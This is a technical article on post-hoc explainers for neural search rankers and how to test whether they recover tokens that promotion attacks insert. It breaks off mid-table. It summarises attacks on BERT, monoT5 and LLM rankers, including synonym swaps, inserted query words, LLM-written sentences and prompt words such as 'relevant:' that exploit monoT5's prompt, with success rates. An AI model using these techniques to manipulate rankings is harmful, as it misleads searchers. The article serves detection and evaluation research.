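# Post-hoc explainers for neural rankers and the detection of adversarial tokens

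## Neural rankers, promoted documents and the question put to explainers

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores how relevant a document is to a query, and a search system orders documents by that score. Small edits to a document can raise its score, and so its position in the results, without making it more useful to the person searching. Post-hoc explainers are methods that take an already trained ranker and assign each word in a document a share of the credit for its score. One could therefore run an explainer on a page that ranks suspiciously high and check whether the words given the most credit are the ones somebody added. How well this works depends partly on how the ranker turns text into a position in a list.

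### From a query to a ranked list

*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage design that nearly all large search systems share. A fast retriever scans millions or billions of documents and keeps several hundred or a thousand candidates. A slower, more precise model, the re-ranker, then orders only those candidates. Google appears to work similarly. In *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak*, Nayak describes cutting tens of thousands of pages to several hundred before a stage that uses machine learning.

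The retriever is often BM25, a formula from the 1990s. It scores a document by adding up one term for each query word the document contains. The term is larger the more often the word occurs in the document and the rarer it is across the collection. Because the terms show how much each word contributed to the score, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) counts BM25 among the inherently explainable models.

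Neural re-rankers offer no such sum. The standard type is the cross-encoder, which takes the query and the document together as one input. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works on. BERT, the 2018 language model behind many cross-encoders, splits a document into sub-word tokens, as *PRADA* (2022), a paper on attacks against rankers, notes; a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The sequence then runs: an opening marker, the query's tokens, a separator, the document's tokens. Layer by layer, the network updates the vector for each token using the vectors of all the others, so the vector for "iron" in a document comes to depend on the query and on the rest of the page. After the last layer the model takes the vector at the opening marker, $h_0$, and applies one linear layer to it:

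$$f(q,d) = w \cdot h_0(q,d) + b$$

Here $q$ is the query, $d$ is the document, and $w$ and $b$ are weights fixed in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same formula in slightly different notation. The formula produces a single number and has no separate term for "iron". Any effect the word has on the score comes through $h_0$, where its contribution is mixed with those of every other token.

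BERT-type models also have a length limit, typically 512 tokens. Xu and colleagues describe the usual workaround for longer documents, which is to split them into passages, score each passage against the query, and combine the scores, for instance by taking the highest. If the highest score is used, an added word affects the document's score only if it is in the passage that ends up with the top score.

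Scores become ranks by sorting. If $C$ is the set of candidates, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{rank}(d) = 1 + \left|\{\,c \in C : f(q,c) > f(q,d)\,\}\right|$$

A cross-encoder scores each query-document pair separately, so editing one document changes only that document's score. The effect on its rank depends on how close the competing documents' scores are. In an example from *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the top five results for "can you do yoga from a chair" have scores between 9.37 and 9.29, so a gain of a tenth of a point would move the fifth document to first place. Where scores are further apart, the same gain might not change a document's rank.

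### The rankers in use in 2026

Cross-encoders of roughly BERT's size are still in use. Google lists BERT among the current systems in its guide to Search ranking, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites a large deployment of BERT-based cross-encoders in Walmart's search engine. They can also outperform much larger models. In *Listwise Cross-Encoder Fine-Tuning vs. Agentic Instruction Tuning for LLM Rerankers* (2026), a cross-encoder with 109 million parameters beat a 4-billion-parameter model from the Qwen3 family at ranking medical procedures, by 2.6 percentage points on a standard measure of how well the first three results are ordered. The small model was fine-tuned on the task, while the large one got only a better prompt.

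Rankers built on large language models differ in their output, which affects how they can be explained. Some, such as monoT5, score one document at a time, as BERT does. Others process all the candidates at once, an approach that *ResRank* (2026) describes as the most effective. A recent example is jina-reranker-v3.5, which Nasika, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *An Efficient Listwise Reranker with Hybrid Attention and Self-Distillation*. It places the query and every candidate in one sequence, so a document's score depends on its competitors' text as well as its own. A general-purpose model given a ranking prompt may produce no scores, in which case an explainer that works by tracking a score cannot be used. In the tests in *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), for example, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna returned the identifiers of the ten candidates they ranked most useful, in order.

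### Promotion attacks, and who has access to what

A promotion attack is an edit meant to raise a document's rank for a query without making the document more relevant. The clean version is the document before the edit, and the inserted tokens are those the attacker adds or substitutes. The edits can range from single characters to phrases, according to *RobustMask* (2025). The motive is commercial, since people give most of their attention to the top results and traffic falls off sharply further down, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*. Attackers have long used crude keyword stuffing for this reason, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues regard it as easy to catch. They worry about attacks that preserve a page's meaning and don't make human readers suspicious.

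Such attacks may need very little text. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) inserted or swapped a single word in documents that BERT and monoT5 re-rankers then scored. They report success rates of up to 91%, with fewer than two tokens changed per document on average. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues give for this field, an attack succeeds if the target document rises in the ranking for its query. Whether it reaches the top few results is measured separately, so a 91% success rate could include many quite small climbs.

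Karmakar and colleagues assume white-box access in their experiments, meaning the attacker can inspect the ranker's parameters and its gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. An attacker with black-box access can only submit queries and see the results, which is closer to what an outsider can do with a commercial search engine.

Explainers can also be white-box or black-box. White-box explainers need the model's parameters, while black-box explainers change the input and observe the output. Anand and colleagues further divide black-box explainers for search into those that receive each document's score and those that receive only the ranking, and they find that most existing work assumes scores. The explainer's access does not depend on the attacker's. A search company investigating an outsider's page has white-box access to its own ranker even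 if the attacker did not, while an outside auditor examining the same page may see only the order of the results.

### An invented example

Suppose someone types the query "symptoms of iron deficiency", and a supplement seller's page ranks 80th among the candidates. The seller inserts five words into the page ("symptoms", "iron", "deficiency", "relevant" and "fatigue"), and the attacked page rises to rank 9. Counting each word as one token, the attack lengthens the page from 95 tokens to 100 and raises the number of times "iron" appears from three to four. This example is made up, including the ranks.

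The seller's choice of words does follow what researchers have observed. In *BERT Rankers are Brittle* (2022), around half of the tokens that promoted partially relevant documents were words from the query, and some adversarial tokens recurred across largely unrelated queries. Three of the seller's five words come from the query. "Fatigue" is related to the subject but isn't in the query, and "relevant" has no connection with iron or health.

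If the ranker is a cross-encoder, the attack changed only the page's own score. Seventy-nine candidates outscored the clean version and eight outscore the attacked one, so the page's score passed 71 others and now lies between those of the documents previously ranked eighth and ninth. The promotion is due entirely to the difference $f(q,d') - f(q,d)$, where $d$ is the clean version and $d'$ is the attacked page. The five words produced that difference together, in combination with the 95 tokens around them. We don't yet know how much each word contributed, and "relevant" may have contributed nothing.

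### What an explainer returns

Post-hoc explainers work on a finished model, unlike methods that build interpretability into the model from the start. They commonly return attributions, which are numbers the explainer assigns to tokens for their contribution to the score or rank. One simple way to get a token's attribution is to delete the token, run the ranker again and record how far the score falls. For the supplement page, the output would be 100 numbers, normally shown as a heatmap over the text or a short list of the highest-scoring words.

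Real rankers do seem to base their scores on a few tokens. Anand and colleagues describe an experiment in which Qiao and colleagues removed tokens from documents one at a time and re-scored the documents with a BERT ranker. Only a few tokens in each document had much effect on the score, and manual inspection showed that many of them exactly matched query words. This is encouraging for detecting inserted query words, but it also calls for caution because unmanipulated pages contain query words too.

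### Three different questions

A reader of the explanation for the supplement page might want to know whether the explainer describes the ranker correctly, whether it points to the attacker's tokens, and whether it can show that somebody manipulated the page. Answering each question means comparing the explanation with something different, so a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the ranker does with a particular input. Testing it requires only the ranker and the page. For example, a tester can keep only the tokens with the highest attributions and check whether the ranker's output stays roughly the same. Tests of this kind, which Anand and colleagues call fidelity-based, work equally well on pages that nobody has attacked.

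Recovery is the extent to which the highest-ranked tokens in an explanation match a list of tokens known in advance, in this case the attacker's. Such lists of correct answers are scarce in this field, and Anand and colleagues call their absence a central problem of explainable AI. Attacks are appealing as a test bed largely because researchers who carry out the attack themselves know exactly which five words they added. However, an explainer is meant to describe what the ranker did, and the list only records what the attacker did.

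Detection means showing that somebody manipulated the page. To test it, the tester needs a collection of attacked and untouched pages, to see whether the explanations differ between them. A moderator has less information, with only one page, no clean version and no list of the changes. Research on attacks already distinguishes whether an attack promotes a page from whether it is noticed. Liu and colleagues list the usual checks, including spam detectors, grammar checkers, a language model's estimate of fluency, and human judges.

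The supplement page shows how the answers can differ. Suppose the ranker's score for the attacked page depends mainly on the three occurrences of "iron" that were there before the attack. A faithful explainer would rank those three highest and some of the words the seller added well below them, so it would recover the added words poorly even though it explained the ranker correctly.

Suppose instead that the top three attributions fall on the inserted "symptoms", "iron" and "deficiency". Recovery looks good, since these are three of the five inserted words. But an explainer would also put them at the top for a hospital's untampered page on iron deficiency if that page's score depends on exact matches with the query, as the experiment by Qiao and colleagues suggests it would. A moderator comparing the two heatmaps would then have no grounds for removing one page and keeping the other.

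Good recovery does not guarantee faithfulness either. A crude rule that highlights every query word on a page would mark three of the seller's five insertions, along with the three original occurrences of "iron", without running the ranker. An explainer that scores well on recovery might be doing little more than matching query words, so any test of recovery on such attacks needs this rule as a baseline.

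## Marking the tokens an attack added and the tokens that raised the score

A recovery test needs a list of correct tokens, which for an attacked page can be either the tokens the attack added or the tokens that raised the score. The tester can find the added tokens by comparing the page with its clean version. Finding the score-raising tokens takes further runs of the ranker, to check whether removing a token, or restoring the original word if the attack substituted it, undoes a measurable part of the promotion. The two lists are identical for some attacks and barely overlap for others.

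### The traces that attacks leave

Substituting synonyms hardly changes a page's length. In an example from *PRADA*, a page about the government of Japan climbs from 60th to 35th place for the query "government does do" after changes such as "today" to "currently" and "useful" to "helpful". None of the substitutes in the published extract is a query word, so a rule that highlights query words would miss them. The method changed 4.0% of the words in web documents and 7.8% in short passages, both from MS MARCO, a public collection of web text. At the collection's average lengths, that is about 45 words per document and four or five per passage.

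The evidence on whether readers notice the substituted words is mixed. In the original study, three labellers judged 85% of the altered documents to be unaltered, close to the 88% for clean documents. But when Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) reran the method on short passages in *EMPRA*, it produced odd phrases such as "health care purveyor" and "vitamins and metallurgical". Length may explain the difference, since the labellers judged long documents and a short passage has fewer words with a decent synonym.

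Other attackers add a few tokens without regard for grammar. *BERT Rankers are Brittle* describes tests that added three tokens to the start of passages from TREC DL, a benchmark that uses MS MARCO text, and five to longer web pages from the ClueWeb09 collection. It reports rank shifts instead of a success rate. On average, three tokens moved a passage from below 50th place into the top three. Five tokens moved the longer pages less, though still by around 80 on a scale where 100 is the largest possible shift.

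About half of the promoting tokens were query words, as the researchers had expected. The ones that recurred across queries, such as "tornadoes" and "hurricane", are harder to explain. When the researchers searched for five tokens that would promote documents for any query, they found "tornadoes" again, along with "earthquakes", "childbirth" and "Wikipedia". These words are not frequent in the collection and have little statistical connection with relevance, and the researchers did not determine why they promote documents. A tester therefore can't tell by reading which of the added tokens raised the score, and a token that seems unrelated to the query, such as "hurricane", might have raised it the most.

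Karmakar and colleagues insert or substitute a single word close to the average meaning of the query. The word need not appear in the query. Their most effective variant raised documents by an average of 8 to 13 places among 100 candidates, and documents ranked roughly 40th to 80th were the easiest to move. A successful one-word insertion is the easiest case to label. Removing the inserted word undoes the whole promotion, so that word must be the one that raised the score.

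An inserted sentence is much harder to divide up. In one example from *EMPRA*, a passage ranked 91st for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" rose to first after the attack added an opening sentence saying that anyone can take a prenatal vitamin during pregnancy. Some of the sentence's words come from the query ("anyone", "take", "prenatal"), while others ("folic acid", "iron", "calcium") were already in the passage. It is also debatable whether this counts as a promotion attack, because the new sentence addresses the question more directly than the clean passage did.

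The main tests used a cross-encoder built on a small language model called MiniLM. When the stand-in ranker was trained on MiniLM's results, the method moved 95.6% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten. With a general-purpose stand-in, it moved 74.3%.

Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, trained large language models to write such sentences, with a rule against answering or repeating the query outright. Their attack, CRAFT, adds about 20 tokens, against about 30 for EMPRA in the same tests. Almost every passage that started between 51st and 100th place rose, but only 44.5% reached the top ten on MS MARCO queries. The figure for EMPRA was 43.5%, far below its original result. Part of the reason may be that 125 of the 200 test queries had failed to yield strong enough attacks when the team was collecting training examples. On the TREC DL queries, CRAFT moved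 about 80% of these passages into the top ten. It was weaker against RankZephyr, a ranker built on a 7-billion-parameter language model, where 88.7% of the MS MARCO passages rose and 19.0% reached the top ten.

The last kind of trace consists of words that echo the ranker's instructions. The monoT5 ranker puts the query and the document into a short prompt that ends with "Relevant:" and scores the document by the probability that the next word is "true". *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the weakness with the query "How long do fleas live?" and the document "Fleas live a long time. Buy flea remedies here." Repeating "true" at the front of the document raises its score from 0.11 to 0.46. These words don't depend on the query, so the same edit can promote a page for many searches.

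The meaning of the added words seems to matter little. On the TREC DL 2019 queries, with the base-sized monoT5, adding five copies of "relevant:" raised documents by an average of 64 places among 1,000 candidates. Five copies of "relevant: false" raised them by 47 places, and five of "relevant: true" by only 31, so adding "true" weakened the attack. The effect also depends on the model, since "relevant:" brought no real gain on the 3-billion-parameter monoT5.

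| Trace | Study | Size of the edit | Rankers and data | Documents that rose | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted synonyms | *PRADA* | 4.0% of words in documents, 7.8% in passages | BERT; MS MARCO | 96.7% of documents, 91.4% of passages | Labellers took 85% for untouched (clean documents: 88%) |
| A few added tokens | *BERT Rankers are Brittle* | 3 tokens (TREC DL) or 5 (ClueWeb09) | BERT; TREC DL and ClueWeb09 | Rank shifts only | Ungrammatical strings |
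| One query-related word | Karmakar and colleagues | 1 word | BERT and monoT5; TREC DL 2019 and 2020 | BERT: 91% and 87%; monoT5: 65% and 59% | Similarity in meaning to the clean text about 0.97 out of 1; no human test |
| Inserted sentence (EMPRA) | Bigdeli and colleagues, 2024 | About 30 tokens | MiniLM and two other cross-encoders; MS MARCO | 99.9% on MiniLM, from ranks 51–100 | Annotators took 59% for untouched (clean passages: 50%) |
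| Inserted sentence (CRAFT) | Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026 | About 20 tokens | MiniLM and four other rankers; MS MARCO and TREC DL | 99.4% on MiniLM and MS MARCO, from ranks 51–100 | Training examples scored 0.77 for acceptable English (clean passages: 0.78) |
| Prompt words | Parry and colleagues | "relevant:" five times | monoT5, base size; TREC DL 2019 and 2020 | 78% and 75% | Repeated word at the start of the text |

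The percentages of documents that rose are hard to compare because any rise, however small, counts as a success. EMPRA reran the synonym method and found that 77.9% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 rose, but only 3.5% reached the top ten. A tester labelling tokens should pick documents whose score rose substantially, since a tiny rise leaves almost no score increase to divide among the edits.

The human test of EMPRA is weak evidence too, because its two annotators suspected half of the clean passages of manipulation and may have been close to guessing. An automatic classifier of acceptable English gave a clearer result, rejecting 22% of clean passages, 28% of those with an EMPRA sentence, and 94% of those with up to 12 ungrammatical tokens at the start. Perplexity filters also rely on this difference.

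### When the added text is the payload

In all of these attacks, the edits promote a page that already contains the payload, which is the content the attacker wants people to read. In the flea example, the payload is the line "Buy flea remedies here", and the added "true" only helps to get it seen. *Led to Mislead*, by Bigdeli and colleagues, draws a similar distinction, but it calls the whole target document the "attack payload" and the text injected to raise its rank the "attack vector".

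Tamber and Lin studied a case that reverses these roles, in which someone injects arbitrary text into a passage that is already relevant. For example, the supplement seller might get an advertisement for iron tablets into a hospital's page on the symptoms of iron deficiency. If the page's score drops only from 7.0 to 6.8, it still ranks high because the hospital's own text answers the query, and people who open it see the advertisement.

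Here the injected advertisement is the payload, and the page's score comes from the hospital's own text. Deleting the advertisement would raise the score by 0.2, so none of the inserted tokens are score-raising ones. An accurate explainer should give the advertisement roughly zero or slightly negative credit and rank the hospital's sentences highest. A tester who graded explanations against the list of inserted tokens would give this one close to zero, and would give full marks to one that wrongly highlighted the advertisement.

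This isn't strictly a promotion attack, since the page didn't rise in the ranking. The seller is using a position the page holds because of somebody else's text. A tester should leave such pages out when averaging recovery over promoted documents. They are still useful as a separate check, which the explainer passes if it doesn't mark the injected text.

### Marking what the attacker added

To mark the added tokens, the tester aligns the clean and attacked versions of the page so that as many words as possible match in the same order. An unmatched word in the attacked version is a substitution if it sits opposite an unmatched word in the clean version, and an insertion otherwise. For a substitution, the tester records both words because the original will be needed later. The tester then transfers the marks from words to the ranker's tokens, since an explainer may give each token of a word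 its own attribution.

For the supplement page, this comparison leaves five of the 100 tokens unmatched. The list has to record positions as well as words, because the seller added only one of the four occurrences of "iron", and an explainer that highlights one of the other three has not found the insertion. Sentences like the one about prenatal vitamins make this problem worse because they are written to reuse the page's vocabulary. If the new "iron" were right next to an old one, comparing the two texts could not show which was new. Researchers who run the attack themselves can avoid the problem by saving the positions as they make the edits.

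The tests in *BERT Rankers are Brittle* kept only the beginning of any document that exceeded BERT's length limit. Adding five tokens at the start of such a document pushes five others off the end, so the ranker receives a text with five insertions and five deletions. The tester should compare the original and attacked versions after this cut, because otherwise part of the change in score may come from words that nobody has marked.

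A list of added tokens suits small edits. When Bigdeli and colleagues asked GPT-4 to promote the prenatal-vitamin passage, it rewrote the whole text, which rose to 33rd place. Comparing the two versions would mark most of the passage as new, so even an explainer that picked words at random would appear to recover the attack quite well. If an attacker only deletes words, there are no inserted tokens for an explainer to find.

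### Undoing the edits and scoring the page again

To find the score-raising tokens, the tester undoes edits on the attacked page and runs the ranker on the result. Let $E$ be the set of all edits and $S$ any group of them, and write $d'_{-S}$ for the attacked page with the edits in $S$ undone. The drop caused by undoing $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = f(q,d') - f(q,d'_{-S})$$

Undoing every edit restores the clean page, so $\Delta(E)$ is the full score increase from the attack. Undoing an insertion means deleting the added word, and undoing a substitution means restoring the original word, because deleting the substitute would produce a text that is neither the clean page nor the attacked one.

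In this invented example, the supplement page scores 2.0 before the attack and 6.0 after it. The tester undoes each of the seller's five word changes separately, starting from the full attacked page each time.

| Edit undone | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| "deficiency" | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| "symptoms" | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| "iron" | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| "relevant" | 6.0 | 0 |
| "fatigue" | 6.0 | 0 |
| all five | 2.0 | 4.0 |

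The single drops add up to 4.5, but the total rise is only 4.0. The two figures would be equal if each word contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others. They differ because some of the gain exists only when two or more of the words are on the page together, and the single tests count that shared gain in full for each word involved.

Undoing several additions together can show which words share part of the score increase. Suppose that undoing "iron" and "deficiency" together gives 3.0, the same score as undoing "deficiency" alone. Then the added "iron" raises the score by half a point only when the added "deficiency" is also present. The single tests counted this half point twice, because undoing either word loses it.

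Testing words one at a time can also miss words that matter. If someone has put "relevant:" at the start of a passage five times, deleting one copy leaves four, and the score may hardly move. A tester who deleted each copy separately might conclude that none of them had any effect, even though deleting all five would undo the promotion. The tester should therefore also undo "relevant" and "fatigue" together on the supplement page, in case either word alone is enough to keep the score up. If the score is still 6.0, neither word raised it in this attack.

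That leaves five inserted tokens on the supplement page, three of which raised the score. A faithful explainer would not mark the other two as raising it.

The tester also has to decide how large a drop counts as measurable. With a threshold of 10% of the total rise, which is 0.4 here, "iron" makes the list, but with 15% it doesn't. The tester should fix the threshold before looking at any explanation, and publish the drops along with the labels so that others can try a different threshold. A tester who sees only ranks might miss the contribution of "iron", because the fall from 6.0 to 5.5 might leave the page's rank unchanged.

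An attacker's own records can't establish which substitutions still contribute to the finished document's rank. *PRADA*, for instance, keeps a substitution only if the document's rank improves at that step, so every synonym in the final text helped when it was added. But later substitutions may have made an earlier one unnecessary. Finding out whether a substitution still contributes requires undoing it in the finished document.

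With five edits, a tester can try all 32 combinations of present and absent edits, but the 45 or so substitutions in a typical *PRADA* document have about 35 trillion combinations. For larger sets of edits, the tester has to choose sensible groups, such as all copies of a repeated word or neighbouring words that form a phrase. For an inserted sentence, it makes sense to undo the whole sentence first and then its phrases. Deleting one word from the middle often breaks the grammar, and the ranker may react to that as well as to the missing word.

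Swapping the inserted word for a neutral one of the same length would keep the sentence intact, but it is hard to know which words are neutral. Parry and colleagues used phrases such as "information: baz" as controls for their prompt words, but phrases containing "information" also promoted documents, by up to 111 places on the smallest monoT5.

The procedure favors simple deletion explainers. To test an inserted word, it removes the word and scores the page again, which is how such an explainer computes the word's attribution. The explainer will therefore tend to agree with the list of score-raising tokens, but that agreement is not evidence that it explains the ranker better than other methods. Group tests reduce the overlap because they can correct the errors of removing one token at a time, which can count a shared gain twice or miss a repeated word. Attacks that choose their tokens by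 gradient may give gradient-based explainers a similar advantage.

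## Explaining one document's score token by token

After marking the added tokens and the score-raising ones, the tester runs an explainer on the attacked page to see which tokens it ranks highest. The most direct explanation for this is pointwise, which accounts for one document's score for one query. White-box pointwise methods use the ranker's gradients, while black-box methods rerun the ranker on altered text. Both involve choices that can change which tokens rank highest.

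### Gradients and integrated gradients

A cross-encoder first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in BERT-base). If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ gives the rate at which the score $f$ changes as each number increases. The simplest gradient explainer uses the length of this gradient as the token's attribution. A length is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that raises the score from one that lowers it.

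Gradient times input fixes this by multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adding up the products. The sum can be positive or negative, and it estimates how far the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the score keeps changing at its current rate.

That assumption can fail. Suppose a score rises by 4 points as some input grows from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat until the input reaches 1. On a page where the input is 1, the gradient is zero, so both methods attribute none of the 4 points to it. Something similar could happen on a page that repeats "relevant:" five times, if adding or removing one copy hardly changes the score.

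Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids the problem by measuring the gradient at many points. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves towards the real input $x$ in $m$ equal steps, and averages the gradients along the way. For entry $j$ of the input, the formula in the survey by Saha and colleagues is, in slightly different notation,

$$IG_j = (x_j - x'_j) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_j}$$

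A token's attribution is the sum of this quantity over the entries of its embedding. In the flat-score example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 8 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 1 gives the correct 4 points.

With enough steps, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. If the sum misses this target, the tester knows that $m$ is too small. Completeness also means that the method explains the difference between the page's score and the baseline's. If the attacked supplement page scores 6.0 and the baseline scores −4.0, integrated gradients divides 10 points among the 100 tokens, and the attack accounts for only 4 of those points.

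### What to use as an empty document

The baseline should represent the absence of information. For images, people often use a plain black picture, but documents have no obvious equivalent. A cross-encoder can score an empty document, but integrated gradients needs a baseline with as many positions as the document being explained. The tester could fill those positions with zero vectors, padding tokens, or mask tokens. None of these is clearly neutral. A zero vector isn't the embedding of any word, and BERT is trained to predict the word that a mask token hides. The ranker has probably never had to score a document made of either, so its score for one may not mean much.

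Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, tested how much this choice matters. DeepSHAP is a white-box method that also needs a comparison input, called a reference. It compares the network's activations for the document with those for the reference, and traces the differences back from the score to the words.

The researchers kept the query the same and tried five reference documents:

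- a document of out-of-vocabulary tokens, which stand for words the model doesn't know
- words that are common across the whole collection
- words that are generic for the particular query, chosen with a language model of its top 1,000 results
- a random document from outside the top 1,000
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

They explained the top three documents for each of 50 difficult queries, using three rankers called DRMM, MatchPyramid and PACRR-DRMM. When they changed the reference, two explanations usually shared less than half of their combined words. For example, DRMM scored a news report about clashes between cult members and student activists at a Nigerian university for the query "cult lifestyles". The word "cult" ranked first with all five references. With the document from the bottom of the results as the reference, the next words were "numbers", "english"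 and "college", and none of the nine words after "cult" appeared in the top ten for any other reference.

No single reference was best for all three rankers. Since the correct explanations were unknown, Fernando and colleagues checked how many of the top words from LIME, a black-box explainer, also appeared in DeepSHAP's explanation. For DRMM, DeepSHAP's top 50 words included 89% of LIME's top ten when the reference used words generic for the query, but only 64% when it was a document from the bottom of the results. Generic words also worked best for PACRR-DRMM, but the researchers judged the out-of-vocabulary document best for MatchPyramid.

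The rankers handle unknown words differently, which may explain part of this. MatchPyramid represents them as zeros, which it also uses for padding, while DRMM discards them and PACRR-DRMM replaces them with the average of all word vectors. The same "empty" document was therefore a different input for each model. The comparison with LIME measures only whether the two explainers agree, and LIME could also be wrong. None of the three rankers uses BERT, so the study doesn't show which reference would suit a modern cross-encoder.

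Using the clean version of an attacked page as the baseline is a good way to find out which substitutions raised the score. After a synonym attack that leaves all the tokens aligned, the attributions add up to exactly the rise in score. Every unedited token has the same embedding in both versions, so $x_j - x'_j$ is zero and the token's attribution is zero, regardless of what the ranker does with it. This baseline is therefore useless for testing whether an explainer can find the edited tokens, because it effectively supplies their positions in advance.

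### Deletion and the Shapley value

Occlusion deletes one token and scores the page again, so it needs no gradients or baseline document. Saha and colleagues describe it as possibly the simplest attribution technique. Its main weakness is double counting. On the supplement page, it counted the half point shared by the added words "iron" and "deficiency" once for each word.

The Shapley value is a way of dividing shared gains like this one. It comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it splits a team's payout among the players. Here the tokens are the players and the score is the payout. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens, and let $v(T)$ be the ranker's score when only the tokens in $T$ are present. The Shapley value of token $i$ is

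$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\right]$$

The bracket is the change in score when token $i$ joins the tokens in $T$. If the tokens arrive one at a time in a random order, the fraction in front is the probability that exactly the tokens in $T$ arrive before token $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in score when token $i$ arrives.

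This example divides the score change among only the seller's five words, with the other 95 tokens always present. It needs two more invented scores: the clean page scores 4.5 with only "deficiency" added and 2.0 with only "iron" added. "Relevant" and "fatigue" make no difference in any combination. The added "iron" therefore raises the score by half a point if "deficiency" was added before it, and by nothing otherwise. "Deficiency" comes before "iron" in half of all orders, so "iron" gets 0.25. The other quarter of a point goes to "deficiency", whose value is 2.75, and "symptoms" gets 1.0. The total is 4.0, as it should be.

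Without a record of which words the seller added, an explainer has to treat all 100 tokens as removable. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets of 100 tokens, too many to compute each token's exact value for a ranker like this. The usual shortcut is to draw a few hundred random orders, add the tokens one at a time in each order, record how much each token changes the score, and average the changes for each token. The changes in each order add up to the full difference in score between the page and the empty document, so the sampled values do too. The individual values still vary from one batch of orders to the next.

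The Shapley value doesn't remove the baseline problem either, because someone must decide what $v(T)$ means when most of the page is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common replacements for the absent parts: a fixed reference, values drawn from a set of references, or values that are plausible given the parts that remain. These can produce different Shapley values when the parts of the input depend on each other, as words in a text do. For example, if "deficiency" is missing from "iron deficiency", a plausible filler will often be "deficiency" itself, so the word will seem to contribute little. Even with a sensible replacement, an inserted token can get a low Shapley value. Some versions of the method explain whole ranked lists.

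### LIME's linear fit

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, estimates all the attributions at once. It makes many altered copies of the document by removing random words, gets the model's output for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z_{ji}$ be 1 if copy $j$ still contains word $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $y_j$ be the output for that copy. Leaving aside any penalty for large weights, the fit chooses the weights $w$ that minimize

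$$\sum_j \pi_j \left(y_j - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{ji}\right)^2$$

Here $\pi_j$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original document, and $w_i$ becomes the attribution of word $i$.

A sum of separate weights can't express that the added "iron" matters only when "deficiency" is present. The fit gives each word part of the shared half point, and the size of that part depends on how much text the copies lose. If copies keep each added word with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the best linear fit gives "iron" $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If they keep each word with probability 0.5, it gives 0.25, the same as the Shapley value. These figures assume an unlimited number of copies, equal values of $\pi_j$ and no penalty on the weights.

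| Added word | Single deletion | LIME, copies keep 90% of added words | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deficiency" | 3.0 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| "symptoms" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "iron" | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| "relevant" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "fatigue" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |

The three methods put the words in the same order here because the shared part is small. They might not on a real page with many overlapping words. Fernando and colleagues did find that LIME's linear models fitted their three rankers well, with an accuracy above 90% on altered documents held out from the fit. A linear model may not fit a cross-encoder as well, but the tester can check by holding out some copies and comparing their predicted scores with the real ones.

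### LIRME and EXS

The original LIME explains classifiers, which output a probability for each class, whereas a ranker outputs a score that may have no fixed scale. LIRME and EXS, the two best-known adaptations of LIME to search, handle this difference in separate ways.

*LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) fits the linear model directly to the ranker's scores, so its weights are in units of score and are easy to compare with the drops that the tester measured by undoing edits. Samples closer to the original document count for more, as *Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) explains. The default fit is a ridge regression, according to Agarwal (2024), in *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval*. Its penalty pulls the weights towards zero, so they may come out smaller than the measured drops.

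*EXS* (Singh and Anand, 2018) first turns the ranker's output into a probability that an altered copy $\tilde d$ is relevant, in one of three ways. Let $d_1$ be the top document and $d_k$ the document in position $k$.

- Top-k binary: the probability is 1 if $\tilde d$ scores higher than $d_k$, and 0 otherwise.
- Score-based: the probability is $1 - \dfrac{f(q,d_1) - f(q,\tilde d)}{f(q,d_1)}$, or 1 if $\tilde d$ scores at least as high as $d_1$.
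- Rank-based: the probability is $1 - \text{rank}(\tilde d)/k$ if $\tilde d$ scores higher than $d_k$, and 0 otherwise.

A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a weighted sum, then learns to predict relevance from the words in each copy. The weight it gives each word is the explanation.

The conversion can throw away much of what the tester wants to know. Suppose that $k$ is 10, the top document scores 8.0 and the tenth scores 5.2. The attacked supplement page and three copies of it, each missing one added word, would get these probabilities:

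| Text | Score | Top-k binary | Score-based | Rank-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked page | 6.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Without the added "iron" | 5.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
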